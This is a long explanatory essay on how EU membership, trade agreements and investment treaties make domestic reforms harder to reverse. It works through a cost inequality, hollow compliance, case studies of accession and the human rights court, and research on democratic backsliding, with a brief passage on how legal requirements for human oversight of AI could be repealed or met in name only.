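# Anchoring domestic reforms through EU membership and international commitments

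## What it means to anchor a reform from outside

A government that passes a reform usually cannot stop a later government from repealing it. Some governments have tried to prevent repeal by promising the reform to outsiders as well as to their own citizens, writing it into the country's terms for joining the European Union, a trade agreement, or a treaty that protects foreign investors. If a later government reverses the reform, the outsiders may withhold money, close a market or sue. An external anchor is a commitment to an outside party that makes a domestic reform harder to reverse. Economists and political scientists also speak of "locking in" a reform, which overstates the effect a little, since such commitments seldom make reversal impossible.

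### The commitment problem

A legislature that can make any law can also repeal any law, including a promise never to change its mind. *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (Law 2005) compares this to the question of whether God can make a stone that He cannot lift. Its main example comes from work by Douglass North and Barry Weingast on the English and French crowns. In the early seventeenth century no legal limit stopped either king from repudiating his debts, and both had a reputation for doing so. The English crown once seized bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safekeeping. Lenders therefore charged kings more interest than they charged the kings' wealthy subjects. After the revolution of 1688, only Parliament could authorise taxes, and the crown could no longer dismiss judges at will. Because the English crown could no longer cheat its creditors, it could borrow far more,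 and at much lower rates. The French crown accepted no such limits and ended in bankruptcy. The limits on the English crown gave it a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off.

The settlement of 1688 moved the problem from the crown to Parliament, which still cannot bind its successors. Law (2005) noted that Parliament therefore could not make a binding commitment to EU membership, and Britain's departure in 2020 confirmed this. American law has a similar rule that one legislature may not bind the next. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, want to discard it. They imagine a statute that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal either the ban or the two-thirds requirement itself. They argue that a government with this power could borrow more cheaply and give citizens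 a steadier basis for their plans. While the traditional rule stands, a simple majority can repeal an ordinary statute despite any clause meant to entrench it.

The government that passed a reform may also come to threaten it. Ginsburg points out in *Locking in Democracy* that a promise has value only if people expect it to be kept, and politicians cannot predict the incentives they will face. A party that strengthens the courts in its first year, when it still remembers being in opposition, may resent them by its fifth.

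The usual domestic way to protect a reform is a constitutional clause. Ginsburg and Versteeg argue in *The Constitutionalization of Democracy* that such clauses constrain politicians, but the judges and legislators who uphold them live under the government they are supposed to restrain. An external anchor gives part of the enforcement to people whom no domestic majority can dismiss.

According to Ginsburg, these outsiders can help by reporting on what the government does, so that voters and interest groups learn of a broken promise. They can also penalize the government for breaking it, or take over the decision altogether. In one of his examples, Italy promised autonomy to the German-speaking population of South Tyrol in a 1946 accord with Austria. Austria kept the right to complain to the United Nations on their behalf, and used it in 1960. Ginsburg argues that the accord made the region's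 autonomy more durable than a statute or even a constitutional provision would have. That is plausible, although we cannot know from a single case how Italy would have behaved without the accord.

He expects new democracies to have the most use for such promises, because their citizens and foreign partners have the least reason to trust them. Consistent with this, his survey of constitutions finds that new democracies tend to be more open to customary international law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding. Ginsburg, Chernykh and Elkins (2008), in *Commitment and Diffusion*, also conclude that adopting international law is a useful way for democracies to lock in particular policies. Constitutional texts are better evidence of what drafters hoped for than of whether the policies lasted.

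### How the three instruments bind

Accession to the European Union first encourages reform by offering membership as a reward. Before the existing members admit a candidate country, it must adopt the acquis, the body of EU law, and meet political standards on matters such as the rule of law. Making a reward depend on stated reforms is called conditionality, and political scientists call the logic behind it the external incentives model. Vachudova, in *Democratization in Postcommunist Europe*, argues that the process itself becomes a commitment, because any later government would lose a great deal by reversing direction. She attributes its force to the fact that candidates needed the EU more than it needed them, that they were closely monitored, and that a country's place in the queue roughly matched its record. In 2005, for example, EU leaders postponed negotiations with Croatia because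 its government had not fully cooperated in handing a general over to the war crimes tribunal in The Hague. The Croatian government protested, then reformed its military, police and judiciary to improve compliance. Once a country has joined, the EU can no longer withhold membership and must rely on membership law instead. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can take a member state to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines, and in some circumstances the other governments can suspend the member's funds or votes.

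Trade agreements rely on retaliation by partners. A country that joins the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers global trade rules, promises the other members certain policies. According to the economists Tang and Wei, writing a reform into such a treaty makes it harder to reverse. If the government breaks its promise, a partner can bring a dispute. If the government loses and still doesn't comply, the partner can get permission to raise barriers against its goods. Exporters in the offending country then lose customers abroad. They know this in advance, which Ginsburg sees as a reason for them to value the promise and lobby for it. The treaty protects only the reforms a country promised, and some countries have promised far more than others. Tang and Wei note that until the end of 1994, some former colonies could join the WTO's predecessor without undertaking any reforms, while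 other developing countries had to negotiate rigorously for entry.

Under an investment treaty, a state can still reverse a reform, but it must pay damages if doing so breaches the treaty. A foreign firm that builds a power station might need twenty years to recover its money. Ministers may sincerely promise not to seize the plant, but they may be out of office in four years. A treaty lets the firm claim compensation from the state before an international tribunal, through investor-state arbitration. Because the treaty protects investments, it protects a domestic reform only where repeal would harm a foreign investor. An investor who loses money because of a reform may even sue over it.

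### When a government reverses

A short inequality sets out the government's choice. Let G be what it expects to gain by reversing the reform. Let D be what reversal would cost it at home in lost votes, protests or concessions to veto players, the domestic actors such as courts or coalition partners whose consent it needs to change the rule. Let p be the chance that outsiders act, and L the loss they impose if they do. The government reverses when

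G > D + pL.

In an invented example, G = 10, D = 4 and L = 12, all in the same unit. If p = 0.8, the government expects to lose 4 + 0.8 × 12 = 13.6 by reversing the reform, which is more than it would gain, so it keeps the reform. If p = 0.3, it expects to lose 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 7.6, which is less than it would gain, so it reverses the reform. The expected loss equals the gain at p = 0.5. The treaty text may be identical in both cases. Because p is the government's own estimate, outsiders who fully intend to act do not deter a reversal if the government does not believe them.

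Ginsburg writes that an international promise can strengthen a commitment as long as there is some chance of an outside penalty for breaking it. Any such chance does make reversal less attractive, but it may not be enough to prevent it. In the invented example, a one-in-ten chance of an outside penalty raises the expected loss from reversal by only 1.2, to 5.2, which is still less than the gain of 10.

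An anchor can also work by raising D, the domestic cost. Suppose that foreign monitors publish what the government is doing and angry voters raise D from 4 to 7. The total at p = 0.3 is then 10.6, and the reform survives even though outsiders will probably never punish anyone. Most of the deterrent comes from people at home, so the anchor depends on them to react.

The inequality also shows how anchors fail. Outsiders may not act at all, because they too lose something when they punish a partner, perhaps trade or an ally's vote, and each may prefer to leave the punishment to another.

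The loss may be too small or come too late to deter reversal. A government with an election next year has little reason to fear a judgment five years away. If it discounts a distant loss by half, L drops from 12 to 6, and even at p = 0.8 it expects to lose only 8.8 by reversing the reform.

The gain from reversal, G, may grow. If it rises from 10 to 14 in the same example, the reform falls at p = 0.8 even though the outsiders' resolve has not changed. This is not always bad, because circumstances change and a reform can outlive its purpose. Law warns of "overcommitment", in which a measure meant to stop a government from breaking its promises permanently hampers it. Governments seem to know the risk. In *Thinking Ahead*, Blake (2013) examined how firmly each of 342 randomly sampled bilateral investment treaties bound the state to treat foreign investors as well as it treats domestic ones.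 Among countries that receive more foreign investment than they send out, governments that expected to stay in power were more likely to keep some flexibility. Blake argues that governments with shorter horizons worry less about losing it. A strict treaty may therefore reflect the preferences of ministers who do not expect to govern under it for long.

Finally, the state may leave. Obligations that are easy to escape are less risky to sign but, as Ginsburg observes, less valuable as commitments for the same reason. An American president can end a treaty alone, even one that needed the Senate's consent to enter into force. Fewer than a fifth of the 295 constitutions in a dataset that Ginsburg cites mention leaving treaties. Similarly, Levinson and Sachs argue in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* that moving decisions to courts, agencies or international bodies protects a policy only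 to the extent that later politicians find the transfer hard to reverse. A country that leaves the EU, however, loses much more than the rule it disliked, and many investment treaties contain a survival clause, which keeps existing investments protected for years after the treaty ends.

### Hollow compliance

A government can also keep a reform on paper while removing its effect in practice. Such hollow compliance falls outside the formula, which describes open reversal and assumes that outsiders can see the breach.

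Posner and Vermeule use a ban on bicycles in a park to show how easily a later legislature can get around a law it may not repeal. It could define bicycles as machines built before 1900, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area". It could also order the park police to concentrate on litter, or give every cyclist who pays a fine a cut in property tax. The ban would stay in force while people cycled through the park. This does not trouble Posner and Vermeule much, because judges routinely decide whether a formally different act amounts to the forbidden one, as in tax cases. Their reply seems weaker for international commitments, because a foreign monitor can read the statutes from a distance but may never learn what the police were told to do.

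In the invented example, hollowing out the reform might bring the government 7 of the 10 it wanted. If few people notice, so that D is 1 and p is 0.1, the government expects to lose only 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.2. A government deterred from open repeal by a loss of 13.6 would still gain from hollowing out the reform. A reform's survival in law after a country joins the EU or signs a treaty is therefore poor evidence that the reform still works.

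### Why safeguards on AI raise the same problem

National rules on artificial intelligence can be repealed as easily as any other reform. Human oversight is people's practical ability to understand, override and stop an AI system, and AI autonomy is how far the system acts or decides without human approval. A parliament might limit AI autonomy by requiring an official to approve every decision to cut off a person's welfare benefits, but the next parliament can drop the requirement by the same simple majority.

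The temptation to do so probably grows over time. Each approval takes staff hours, and as the systems improve, doing without the official saves more. Firms and ministries may also argue that rivals abroad manage without one. In the inequality, G rises, while D may stay low because many of the people the approval step protects do not know it exists.

A government can also easily comply with a human oversight requirement in name only. An official who has eight seconds for each case and no way to check why the system reached its answer can still sign the form, and the law requiring a signature remains in force. An outside party that wanted to hold a government to human oversight would have to find out what the official can do in those eight seconds, which is much harder to inspect than a tariff or a confiscated factory.

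## The view that outside commitments hold reforms in place

Supporters of external anchors believe that outside commitments hold reforms in place. They point out that the governments with the most reason to fear that their successors would undo their reforms have been the most eager to make such commitments.

### Why new democracies wanted a human rights court

The best historical evidence for this view concerns the European Convention on Human Rights, under which individuals can take their own government to a court in Strasbourg. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, Moravcsik asked why any government would create a court to restrain itself. Britain and similar democracies resisted doing so in the negotiations of 1949 and 1950. Their resistance is hard to square with the answers most scholars had given, which were that powerful democracies force such rules on weaker states or that idealists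 in the older democracies persuade everyone else. Both answers imply that these democracies should have led the negotiations.

Moravcsik compared governments on whether every member should have to accept the court's jurisdiction and let individuals bring cases. These two rules decided whether the convention would have any force. The six countries that had been continuous democracies only since some date between 1920 and 1950 (Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy and West Germany) all wanted both rules to be compulsory. Of the seven older democracies, only Belgium agreed, and it did so late. Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden opposed at least one of the rules, while Luxembourg opposed or abstained. Greece and Turkey, where democracy was shaky, were also opposed.

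In Moravcsik's explanation, a government that accepts such a court gives up some freedom to act, which he calls the sovereignty cost, but makes it harder for a later government to dismantle democracy. Secure democracies gain little from this, and dictatorships do not want it. New democracies with strong enemies at home gain most, as Ginsburg would also expect. In France, for example, the Communist Party had more voters than any other party. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the convention's chief French advocate, asked whether Fascism would have triumphed in Italy if an international court had tried the murder of the politician Giacomo Matteotti.

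British ministers did not fear that extremists would win power. Government records show that officials believed the convention matched British law in all but a few trivial cases, but they still objected to it. One ministerial brief warned that it would invite "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type" to sue. The Lord Chancellor worried that judges could no longer jail litigants who threw eggs at them. Politicians on the continent had similar worries, but they accepted the inconvenience because they wanted protection against extremists who might win power. Britain signed only after its negotiators had made both rules optional.

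Moravcsik also checked other explanations. Having colonies does not explain the pattern, since among the countries with colonies, France and Belgium supported a binding court while Britain and the Netherlands did not. A tradition of parliamentary sovereignty, support for European federalism and wartime invasion by Germany do not explain it any better. The sample is small, at fifteen countries, but the split is clear enough that it would remain if France or Turkey were moved to another category.

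This is strong evidence about why governments sign, but much weaker evidence that signing protects anything, because nobody knows whether Italian or French democracy would have failed without the convention. The motive may also be less common elsewhere. Simmons, in *Why Commit?*, examined global data on the six core United Nations human rights treaties and found little sign that democracies used them to lock in reforms, though she still thought the explanation persuasive for Europe. Enforcement may explain the difference. Moravcsik confined his argument to commitments with a working remedy and considered the UN system notably weak.

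He extended the argument to economic policy. He suggested that governments should make binding commitments abroad when they fear what future politics may bring and foreign governments broadly share their position. These commitments must also give people at home a reason to support the existing policy. He thought Mexico's entry into the North American Free Trade Agreement fitted these conditions. Mexico won relatively few economic concessions from the United States and Canada, which led many analysts to conclude that it mainly wanted to convince people that its market reforms would last.

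### Candidacy as a signal to investors

Vachudova's claim that the accession process commits later governments rests partly on how that process affects investors' expectations. After 1989 a company thinking of building a factory in Slovakia or Romania had reason to doubt that reform would continue, because many post-communist governments had stopped halfway, at a point that suited well-connected insiders. A minister's assurances could not remove that doubt, but progress towards membership helped, because it gave governments much more to lose by reversing reforms. Credit rating agencies, including Moody's, adjusted their ratings in response to the EU's published assessments, so a poor assessment could hurt a government long before it delayed accession.

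Vachudova argues that seeking EU membership protected economic reform from both recessions and changes of government. She studied five countries whose voters had removed illiberal rulers between 1996 and 2000, and found that reform sometimes slowed, especially in Serbia, but was never sharply reversed. Changes of government are the harder test, but in Romania and Croatia, parties that had once governed illiberally returned to office and kept meeting the EU's requirements, on some measures better than the reformers they replaced. Hardly any party with a chance of governing in a candidate country still openly opposed membership.

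Vachudova herself raises the possibility that the EU favoured countries that would have reformed anyway. With this in mind, she chose countries that had been under illiberal rule for much of the 1990s and were not obvious reformers. She also compared them with Ukraine, whose new government promised sweeping reforms after the Orange Revolution of 2004 and asked for the prospect of EU membership to anchor them. The EU refused, and the reforms stalled in a divided parliament and a corrupt administration. Vachudova thought it too early to draw a firm conclusion, and Ukraine differed from the candidates in many other ways.

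Bosnia and Herzegovina is a harder case for her argument. Leaders of all three of its constituent peoples said they wanted to join the EU, but they would not accept the constitutional changes that membership required. Their power depended on ethnic rivalry, so they stood to lose more from those changes than they would gain from membership, even though membership was a large reward.

### The external incentives model

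Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by Conditionality*, drew on case studies from many policy areas and concluded that their external incentives model best explained why candidates adopted EU rules. *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier 2017) reviewed more than a decade of further research to test the model on new members and the remaining candidates. In the model, a government compares the reward with the burden of complying, and complies if the reward is greater. Four factors affect that comparison.

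Clear conditions help because a government needs to know what it must do. If the EU asks only for a better judiciary, ministers can delay, do too little or pass the wrong law. The government also needs to know which conditions the EU will insist on. The EU set detailed benchmarks on the rule of law for later candidates, opening those parts of the negotiations first and closing them last. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier nevertheless treat clarity as a secondary influence.

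Rewards work better when they are large, material and close. Membership is a stronger incentive than an association agreement because it brings money and votes in EU decisions, but a government will not accept serious political damage today for membership at some unknown date. Smaller rewards can work if they come soon. In 2011 the EU made clear that Serbia could not advance toward membership without a constructive dialogue with Kosovo. The Serbian government complied, and the European Commission promptly recommended the country for official candidate status.

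Conditions are credible only if a candidate believes that the EU will grant the reward if the candidate complies and withhold it otherwise. The EU's superior bargaining power makes the threat to withhold the reward more credible but the promise to grant it less so, because a union that hardly needs another member can turn one away even after it has complied. Macedonia, now North Macedonia, applied for membership in 2004 and changed its laws eagerly. The Commission repeatedly recommended opening negotiations, but from 2009 Greece blocked them in a dispute over the country's name. Reform slowed after 2010 while the government increased its control over the state. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier consider credibility the most important of the four factors.

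The last factor is the domestic cost. Political conditions are usually harder for a government to accept than market rules. An independent court may threaten a ruling party's hold on office, which a product safety standard seldom does. Veto players who would lose from a reform make it harder still, and some governments lack the staff or money to carry it out. Other governments want the reform and use the EU's demand to overcome resistance at home. "Cost" therefore covers different things, and Buscaneanu and Li (2024), in *The External Incentives Model Embedded*, separate the costs of domestic transformation from those of regulation when they apply the model to the EU's eastern neighbours.

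After accession, only sanctions remain, so the loss L in the inequality G > D + pL usually shrinks, and the probability p depends on who decides to punish. The Commission can act by itself against breaches of single market law. Suspending a member's rights for breaches of democratic principles, under Article 7 of the EU treaty, could harm that member far more, but every other government must first agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. The model therefore implies that compliance will get worse after accession, and more so for democratic principles than for single market law.

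The table puts Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's comparison into words.

| Setting | Incentive | Credibility | Domestic cost | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central and eastern Europe before accession | Very large | Good | Moderate | Good |
| The same countries after accession, market law | Small | Good | Low | Good |
| The same countries after accession, democracy | Large on paper | Weak threat | High | Poor |
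| Western Balkans and Turkey before accession | Very large | Weak promise | High | Poor |

The second row does not fit the model well, as Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier acknowledge. From 2008 to 2015, most new members received fewer formal warnings for breaking EU law than most old ones, with Poland the main exception. In *Compliance after conditionality*, Sedelmeier attributes this to lasting effects of candidacy, including governments that associate obeying EU law with being a good member. Governments that had built specialised offices to apply EU law also complied better. If this is right, a reward can keep influencing governments after it has been granted, through officials and habits that the inequality leaves out.

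The prediction was more accurate for democracy. Levitz and Pop-Eleches had found no early backsliding, but by 2017 the governments of Hungary and Poland had weakened democratic checks, and EU pressure had failed to stop them. The model more easily explains why that pressure failed than why those two countries were the worst cases.

### Signing a treaty against one's own future conduct

A government may want a trade agreement to bind itself, not just its successors. *The Value of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Political Pressures* (Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, 1998) showed why such an agreement might be worth having even when a minister dislikes tariffs and could refuse the lobbyists who ask for them.

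Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare model a country too small to influence world prices, so it cannot be signing a trade agreement to buy or sell on better terms. Its government cares about general welfare and about lobbies' contributions. In the usual theory of lobbying, such a government has no reason to shut the lobbies out, because their contributions at least make up for the harm a tariff does. Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare get a different result by assuming that capital can move between industries only in the long run.

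Investors who expect the government to give in to lobbying later put more money into an industry such as steel than they would under free trade. Once the mills are built, their owners ask for a tariff and offer the government contributions. These have to compensate the government only for the harm the tariff will do from then on, not for what the economy has already lost because too much capital went into steel. Signing a treaty before the mills are built prevents that earlier loss, because investors then know not to count on a tariff.

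For example, suppose that a tariff on existing mills is worth 10 to their owners and does harm that the government values at 4. The owners must pay the government at least 4 for the tariff, and the two sides bargain over the remaining 6. Suppose also that the earlier misdirection of capital caused a loss of 3. If the owners pay only 4, the government ends up 3 worse off than under free trade, and it should sign the treaty. If it gets half of the 6, it receives 7 in total, which exactly covers the two losses. If it gets more than half, it does better by staying free to sell protection.

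A government that bargains hard with its lobbies may refuse to sign a treaty, and so may one that cares only about contributions, since it does not mind the wasted capital. A government that cares only about general welfare needs no treaty, because it would refuse the lobbies anyway. If capital cannot move between industries, expectations cannot misdirect it, and governments lose this reason to sign. The governments most likely to want this sort of anchor care about both welfare and contributions and know that they will be in a weak position when they bargain with lobbies.

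Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare (2005), in *A Political-Economy Theory of Trade Agreements*, later combined this motive with that of improving the terms of trade. In this model, governments tend to prefer a ceiling on tariffs to an exact level. Tariffs fall sharply at first because of the terms-of-trade motive, then gradually because governments want to escape domestic pressure. The gradual decline is faster where capital moves more easily. The original argument assumes that the treaty holds once signed. It explains why a government might want an anchor, but not whether actual agreements changed policy, which Tang and Wei examined with data.

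### Rewards that change who lobbies

A lobbying model published in the *Review of International Organizations* in 2010 describes another way conditionality could keep working after a government has received the reward. The model concerns state capture, in which an organised interest group can determine what the state does.

In the model, an established firm pays the government, legally or otherwise, to keep competitors out of its market. Without the payment, the government would prefer no barriers. While the country is a candidate, the EU insists on open competition, and a new firm enters. After accession the EU's pressure ends, but the new firm remains. Both firms would now benefit from keeping out the next competitor, so each prefers that the other pay for the barrier. The lobbying may therefore collapse, in which case barriers stay low without EU pressure.

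The argument depends on how quickly the returns to extra lobbying diminish. If they diminish too slowly, the firms face a coordination problem in which either both lobby or neither does, and if both lobby, they obtain higher barriers than a single firm would have. Letting in a competitor can therefore make capture worse, but the author excluded this case by assumption.

The author tested the model in two ways. The first test followed Eastern European countries over time and compared their competition policy, rated on a scale from 1 to 4, before and after the EU received their applications. It controlled for general trends and lasting differences between countries. Applicant status was associated with stronger competition policy. The author considered this consistent with the theory but did not claim that it showed causation, since countries that apply may differ from those that do not. The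 sample was too sparse for the usual method of matching applicants with similar non-applicants.

The second test used surveys that asked firms whether they lobbied. It examined how their answers related to the entry of new firms during the application period, allowing for differences between countries and industries. The author described such tests as "supportive, if not conclusive". The survey asked for a yes or no and did not distinguish lobbying from bribery, which some firms will have been unwilling to report. Both tests centre on the application period, so they provide more evidence on how candidacy changed the market than on whether the change survived years of membership. The effect may be the opposite elsewhere. An article published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2019) argued that conditionality had unintentionally strengthened the informal networks behind state capture in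 the Western Balkans.

### If outsiders have little reason to punish

If each outsider leaves punishment to the others, the probability of punishment, p, is small, and outside commitments should not hold reforms in place. Moravcsik accepts that outsiders behave this way. Governments almost never bring cases against one another under the human rights convention, although it allows them to.

Moravcsik replies that most of the negotiators expected enforcement to happen mainly at home, with judgments from the court in Strasbourg prompting a domestic response. The right of individuals to sue matters because a prisoner or a dismissed soldier has a reason to bring a case even when no foreign government does. Moravcsik reported that governments had changed laws, reopened trials or paid damages in hundreds of cases. When the court ruled against Britain's exclusion of homosexuals from the armed forces,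 the government immediately said it would comply.

The other accounts contain similar replies. In Vachudova's account, investors act to protect their own money, and in the lobbying model, firms stop paying for barriers without anyone abroad having to punish them. The reply works less well for Article 7, which requires governments to act against another member government. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier also found the threat least believable there.

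British ministers in 1950 seem to have taken the domestic mechanism seriously. Sceptical officials feared that the convention would mobilise groups at home, though even they had little fear of foreign intervention. The Lord Chancellor foresaw that a future government "might be forced to concede" the court's jurisdiction, and the cabinet wanted a right to withdraw on six months' notice. Over the next five decades every West European government accepted the clauses that Britain had fought to keep optional. These governments were growing more confident that their democracies were safe, so Moravcsik does not think lock-in was the main reason. He suspects that membership had encouraged new demands for rights, much as the officials had feared.

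## The view that they fail without defenders at home, or do harm

Moravcsik's defence of the Strasbourg court already relies on people at home to do most of the enforcing. Some critics of external anchors go further, accepting that outside pressure can start a reform but arguing that the reform lasts only if someone inside the country has the will and the power to keep it. Others make the graver charge that integration weakens the parliaments, parties and courts that would have to defend the reform.

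### Who kept the gender equality offices

EU rules on the equal treatment of women and men at work are a good place to look for such defenders, because some governments wanted these rules and others only tolerated them. A 2002 directive required member states to have, by October 2005, an institution that promotes equal treatment. The countries that joined in May 2004 could therefore enter without one, although some governments set theirs up early.

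Sedelmeier (2009), in *Post-accession compliance with EU gender equality legislation in post-communist new member states*, examined how the Czech Republic, Hungary, Lithuania and Slovenia wrote the EU's rules into national law and what powers they gave their equality institutions. He found no significant difference between compliance before and after accession. Hungary, Lithuania and Slovenia complied well overall, while the Czech Republic did considerably worse in both periods. Countries complied well either when they had few burdensome changes to make or when a strong social democratic government coincided with campaign groups that knew EU gender equality law in detail. The EU made the same demands of all four countries, so its pressure alone cannot explain why they differed.

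A later case study of five new members examined what happened to these institutions when the government no longer wanted them, comparing the countries by the governing parties' preferences and the presence of veto players. Institutions survived only where the governing parties still favoured them or veto players could block their removal. For instance, a coalition partner that threatens to leave the government can save an equality office that the prime minister wants to close.

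Before accession, veto players tend to obstruct reform, but afterwards they can protect what the country has already adopted. In the inequality G > D + pL, they keep the domestic cost D high after the outside loss L has shrunk. But if a country joined without a proper equality institution, opponents of such an institution could go on blocking it. The study found that it was easier to undo an earlier change than to make up for a missing one. Schwellnus and colleagues had found a broadly similar pattern for minority rights.

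The study also shows that every member state violates older directives less often than newer ones, partly because a government that misses the deadline for passing a law stops being in breach once it passes it. A country's good compliance with rules it adopted as a candidate is therefore weak evidence of lock-in, unless the gap between its compliance with old and new rules is unusually wide.

An office that survives may still do little. Dobrotić, Matković and Zrinščak (2013), in *Gender Equality Policies and Practices in Croatia*, observed that the EU added gender equality to accession negotiations rather late and that the result was often "paper compliance", although it did open a public discussion. In Poland, campaigners had expected membership to oblige the state to change, and in 2001 the country created a government plenipotentiary for the equal status of women and men. Polak, in *State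 Feminism in Poland*, nevertheless calls Poland a case of "institutional unstickiness". The European Commission's *National gender equality bodies* lists a specialised equal opportunities ombudsman for Lithuania and general human rights commissioners for Hungary and Poland, but it does not show how many complaints they pursue.

The evidence is narrow, covering only five countries and one field of policy. An equality office also threatens few politicians' hold on power, whereas a government that wants to control the courts has a reason to remove the veto players, as Viktor Orbán's government did in Hungary when it wrote a new constitution after 2010. The finding is therefore more convincing for ordinary policy reforms than for democratic checks.

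### How membership might weaken parliaments and parties

If reforms need defenders at home, it matters whether integration strengthens or weakens those defenders. Meyerrose (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of Democracy Promotion*, argued that international organisations which support democracy unintentionally make backsliding more likely in new democracies. These organisations work closely with leaders and help countries hold elections, but neglect parties, legislatures and courts.

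The argument begins with the executive, meaning the head of government, ministers and the officials under them. Ministers and officials do the work of adopting the acquis, the body of EU law, which Meyerrose (2024), in *Five Questions on the State of Democracy in Europe*, puts at 100,000 pages. In Hungary and Poland the EU paid for programmes to help the bureaucracy handle this work, but did far less for the institutions meant to check the politicians who ran it. After accession the executive still represents the country in Brussels and has considerable control over the EU funds it receives.

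Membership also removes subjects from domestic politics. Once the EU decides the tariffs and factory subsidies that two parties have always fought over, neither can credibly promise anything different, and their programmes start to look alike. They still need votes, so they talk about the nation and its enemies instead. Parliament has less of substance to debate, and its members get less practice at scrutinising a government. According to Meyerrose, a leader who cannot win on policy or better public services has more reason to stay in office by dismantling the checks on his power, and a weak parliament makes that easier.

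Vachudova counted it as a success that parties in candidate countries came to accept the EU's requirements. Meyerrose argues that this agreement left party systems underdeveloped and so gave nationalists an opening among disappointed voters after accession. The two scholars disagree less about candidacy itself than about its later effects.

Meyerrose compared Hungary and Poland with Spain and Portugal in the *Review of International Organizations*. Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, before the Maastricht Treaty of the early 1990s extended the EU's powers and before the EU wrote down formal democratic conditions for candidates. She followed each pair for 17 years after accession, to 2003 for Spain and Portugal and to 2021 for Hungary and Poland. She looked at changes in the strength of institutions because Spain and Portugal may have started with better ones. Institutions weakened in Hungary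 and Poland without a comparable decline in Spain and Portugal. Spain even improved after joining on a measure where it scored rather low, whether parliament investigates the executive.

The comparison is suggestive, but the 17 years include the 2008 financial crisis for Hungary and Poland and not for Spain and Portugal. Other countries that joined in 2004 faced the same demands but did not backslide in the same way. Meyerrose suggests that parties based on ethnic minorities may have helped some of them by giving politicians disputes over rights and liberties to compete on, whereas Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic have no significant minorities of this kind. That may be right, but it also means that membership does not produce backsliding by itself.

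### The cross-national evidence

In a 2020 article, Meyerrose reported that membership in organisations associated with democracy promotion makes backsliding more likely across new democracies. She tests this more fully in the manuscript of *Eroding Democracy from the Outside In*, a book published in 2026. The test covers 81 countries that were at least minimally democratic in 1996, follows them to 2022, and counts their memberships in 76 international organisations. She defines backsliding as any fall, however slight, over five years in the liberal democracy index of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that draws on expert ratings. The index runs from 0 to 1 and covers the rule of law, individual rights and checks on the executive. About 47 per cent of her observations show such a fall.

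She does not expect every organisation to do harm, and her tests concern those that score above average on at least one of three features: pooling, delegation and policy scope. Pooling means that governments take decisions together that bind even those who voted against them. Delegation means that the organisation's own bodies decide without the governments' control. Policy scope is the number of subjects an organisation covers. The Council of Europe scores high on pooling and delegation, partly because of its human rights court, so the anchor that Moravcsik studied is a possible cause of backsliding in her analysis.

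In new democracies, more memberships of any of these kinds were associated with worse results over the following five years. When she added old democracies such as Norway and Sweden, the result for pooling was statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level, but the other two were significant only at 90 per cent. The association with pooling appears within three years. The associations with delegation and policy scope take longer to appear, which she attributes to the time parties need to adapt their programmes.

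The manuscript presents the coefficients as the effect of one extra membership, which is hard to believe because the average state in the sample belonged to about 20 organisations with high pooling and its score barely moved. The coefficients appear to be in standard deviations, a measure of how widely values spread. If so, about eight more memberships in such organisations go with a score roughly 0.02 lower after five years. By comparison, Hungary's score fell by about 0.43 between 2009 and 2022. Integration might therefore add a little to the risk in many countries, but it would explain only a small part of the worst cases.

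Meyerrose also tested each step of her mechanism. She used five V-Dem measures for the executive, including how far courts and legislatures constrain it and whether it respects the constitution. She measured policy room by how distinct party programmes are and how much tax the government collects. The table gives the statistically significant results.

| Organisations with high | Checks on the executive | Room for domestic policy |
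|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Weaker on all five measures | Lower tax revenue |
| Delegation | Weaker courts, less respect for the constitution | Party programmes more alike |
| Policy scope | Less respect for the constitution | Party programmes more alike, lower tax revenue |

Support for mainstream parties fell as memberships increased, while nationalist and populist parties gained. Most of this fits the argument, although tax revenue is a doubtful measure of governments' freedom to set policy, since governments also cut taxes by choice.

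Two further results are more persuasive. Membership in weak organisations, which cannot enforce decisions on their members, had no significant association with backsliding, and neither did membership in organisations that deal with technical subjects such as transport or health. Membership in organisations with powers over trade, welfare or foreign policy did have a significant association. If this arose only because some countries with fragile democracies also tend to join organisations, it should have appeared for the weak and technical organisations too.

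Older research found that members of international organisations tend to be more democratic, and Meyerrose finds the same when she includes autocracies and looks at levels of democracy rather than changes. This can be true even if organisations do some damage in countries that are already democratic, because they may draw their members from the more democratic countries or help dictatorships make the transition to democracy.

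### Why backsliding governments go unpunished

Meyerrose's argument concerns how backsliding starts. In 2020, the political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen argued that it then continues inside a union of democracies because the EU had fallen into an "authoritarian equilibrium", in which nobody with the power to end the backsliding has enough reason to do so.

EU membership can help a government that is weakening democracy at home. National parties sit in European groups in the European Parliament, and group leaders need every delegation's votes. A group therefore has a reason to shield a member party that is undermining democracy, and it loses little support by doing so because few voters in other countries notice. Orbán's party, Fidesz, belonged to the largest group until 2021. Governments also distribute much of the EU money their countries receive and can use it to reward their supporters.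 Free movement lets citizens who dislike the government take a job in Vienna or Berlin, which leaves fewer critics to vote and protest, and the money emigrants send home eases discontent.

Each part shifts the inequality toward reversal. Protection by party allies lowers p, the chance that outsiders act. Emigration lowers D, the penalty at home. EU money raises G by making control of the state more valuable. Membership can thus weaken the deterrent it was meant to provide, even though L remains nominally large.

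Emigration is the hardest part to verify, because people also leave for better wages and nobody can observe how they would have voted if they had stayed. The equilibrium can also break, as when Polish voters ended the Law and Justice party's majority in 2023. Meyerrose called this encouraging but still thought the EU would have to change its political structure fundamentally to escape the problem.

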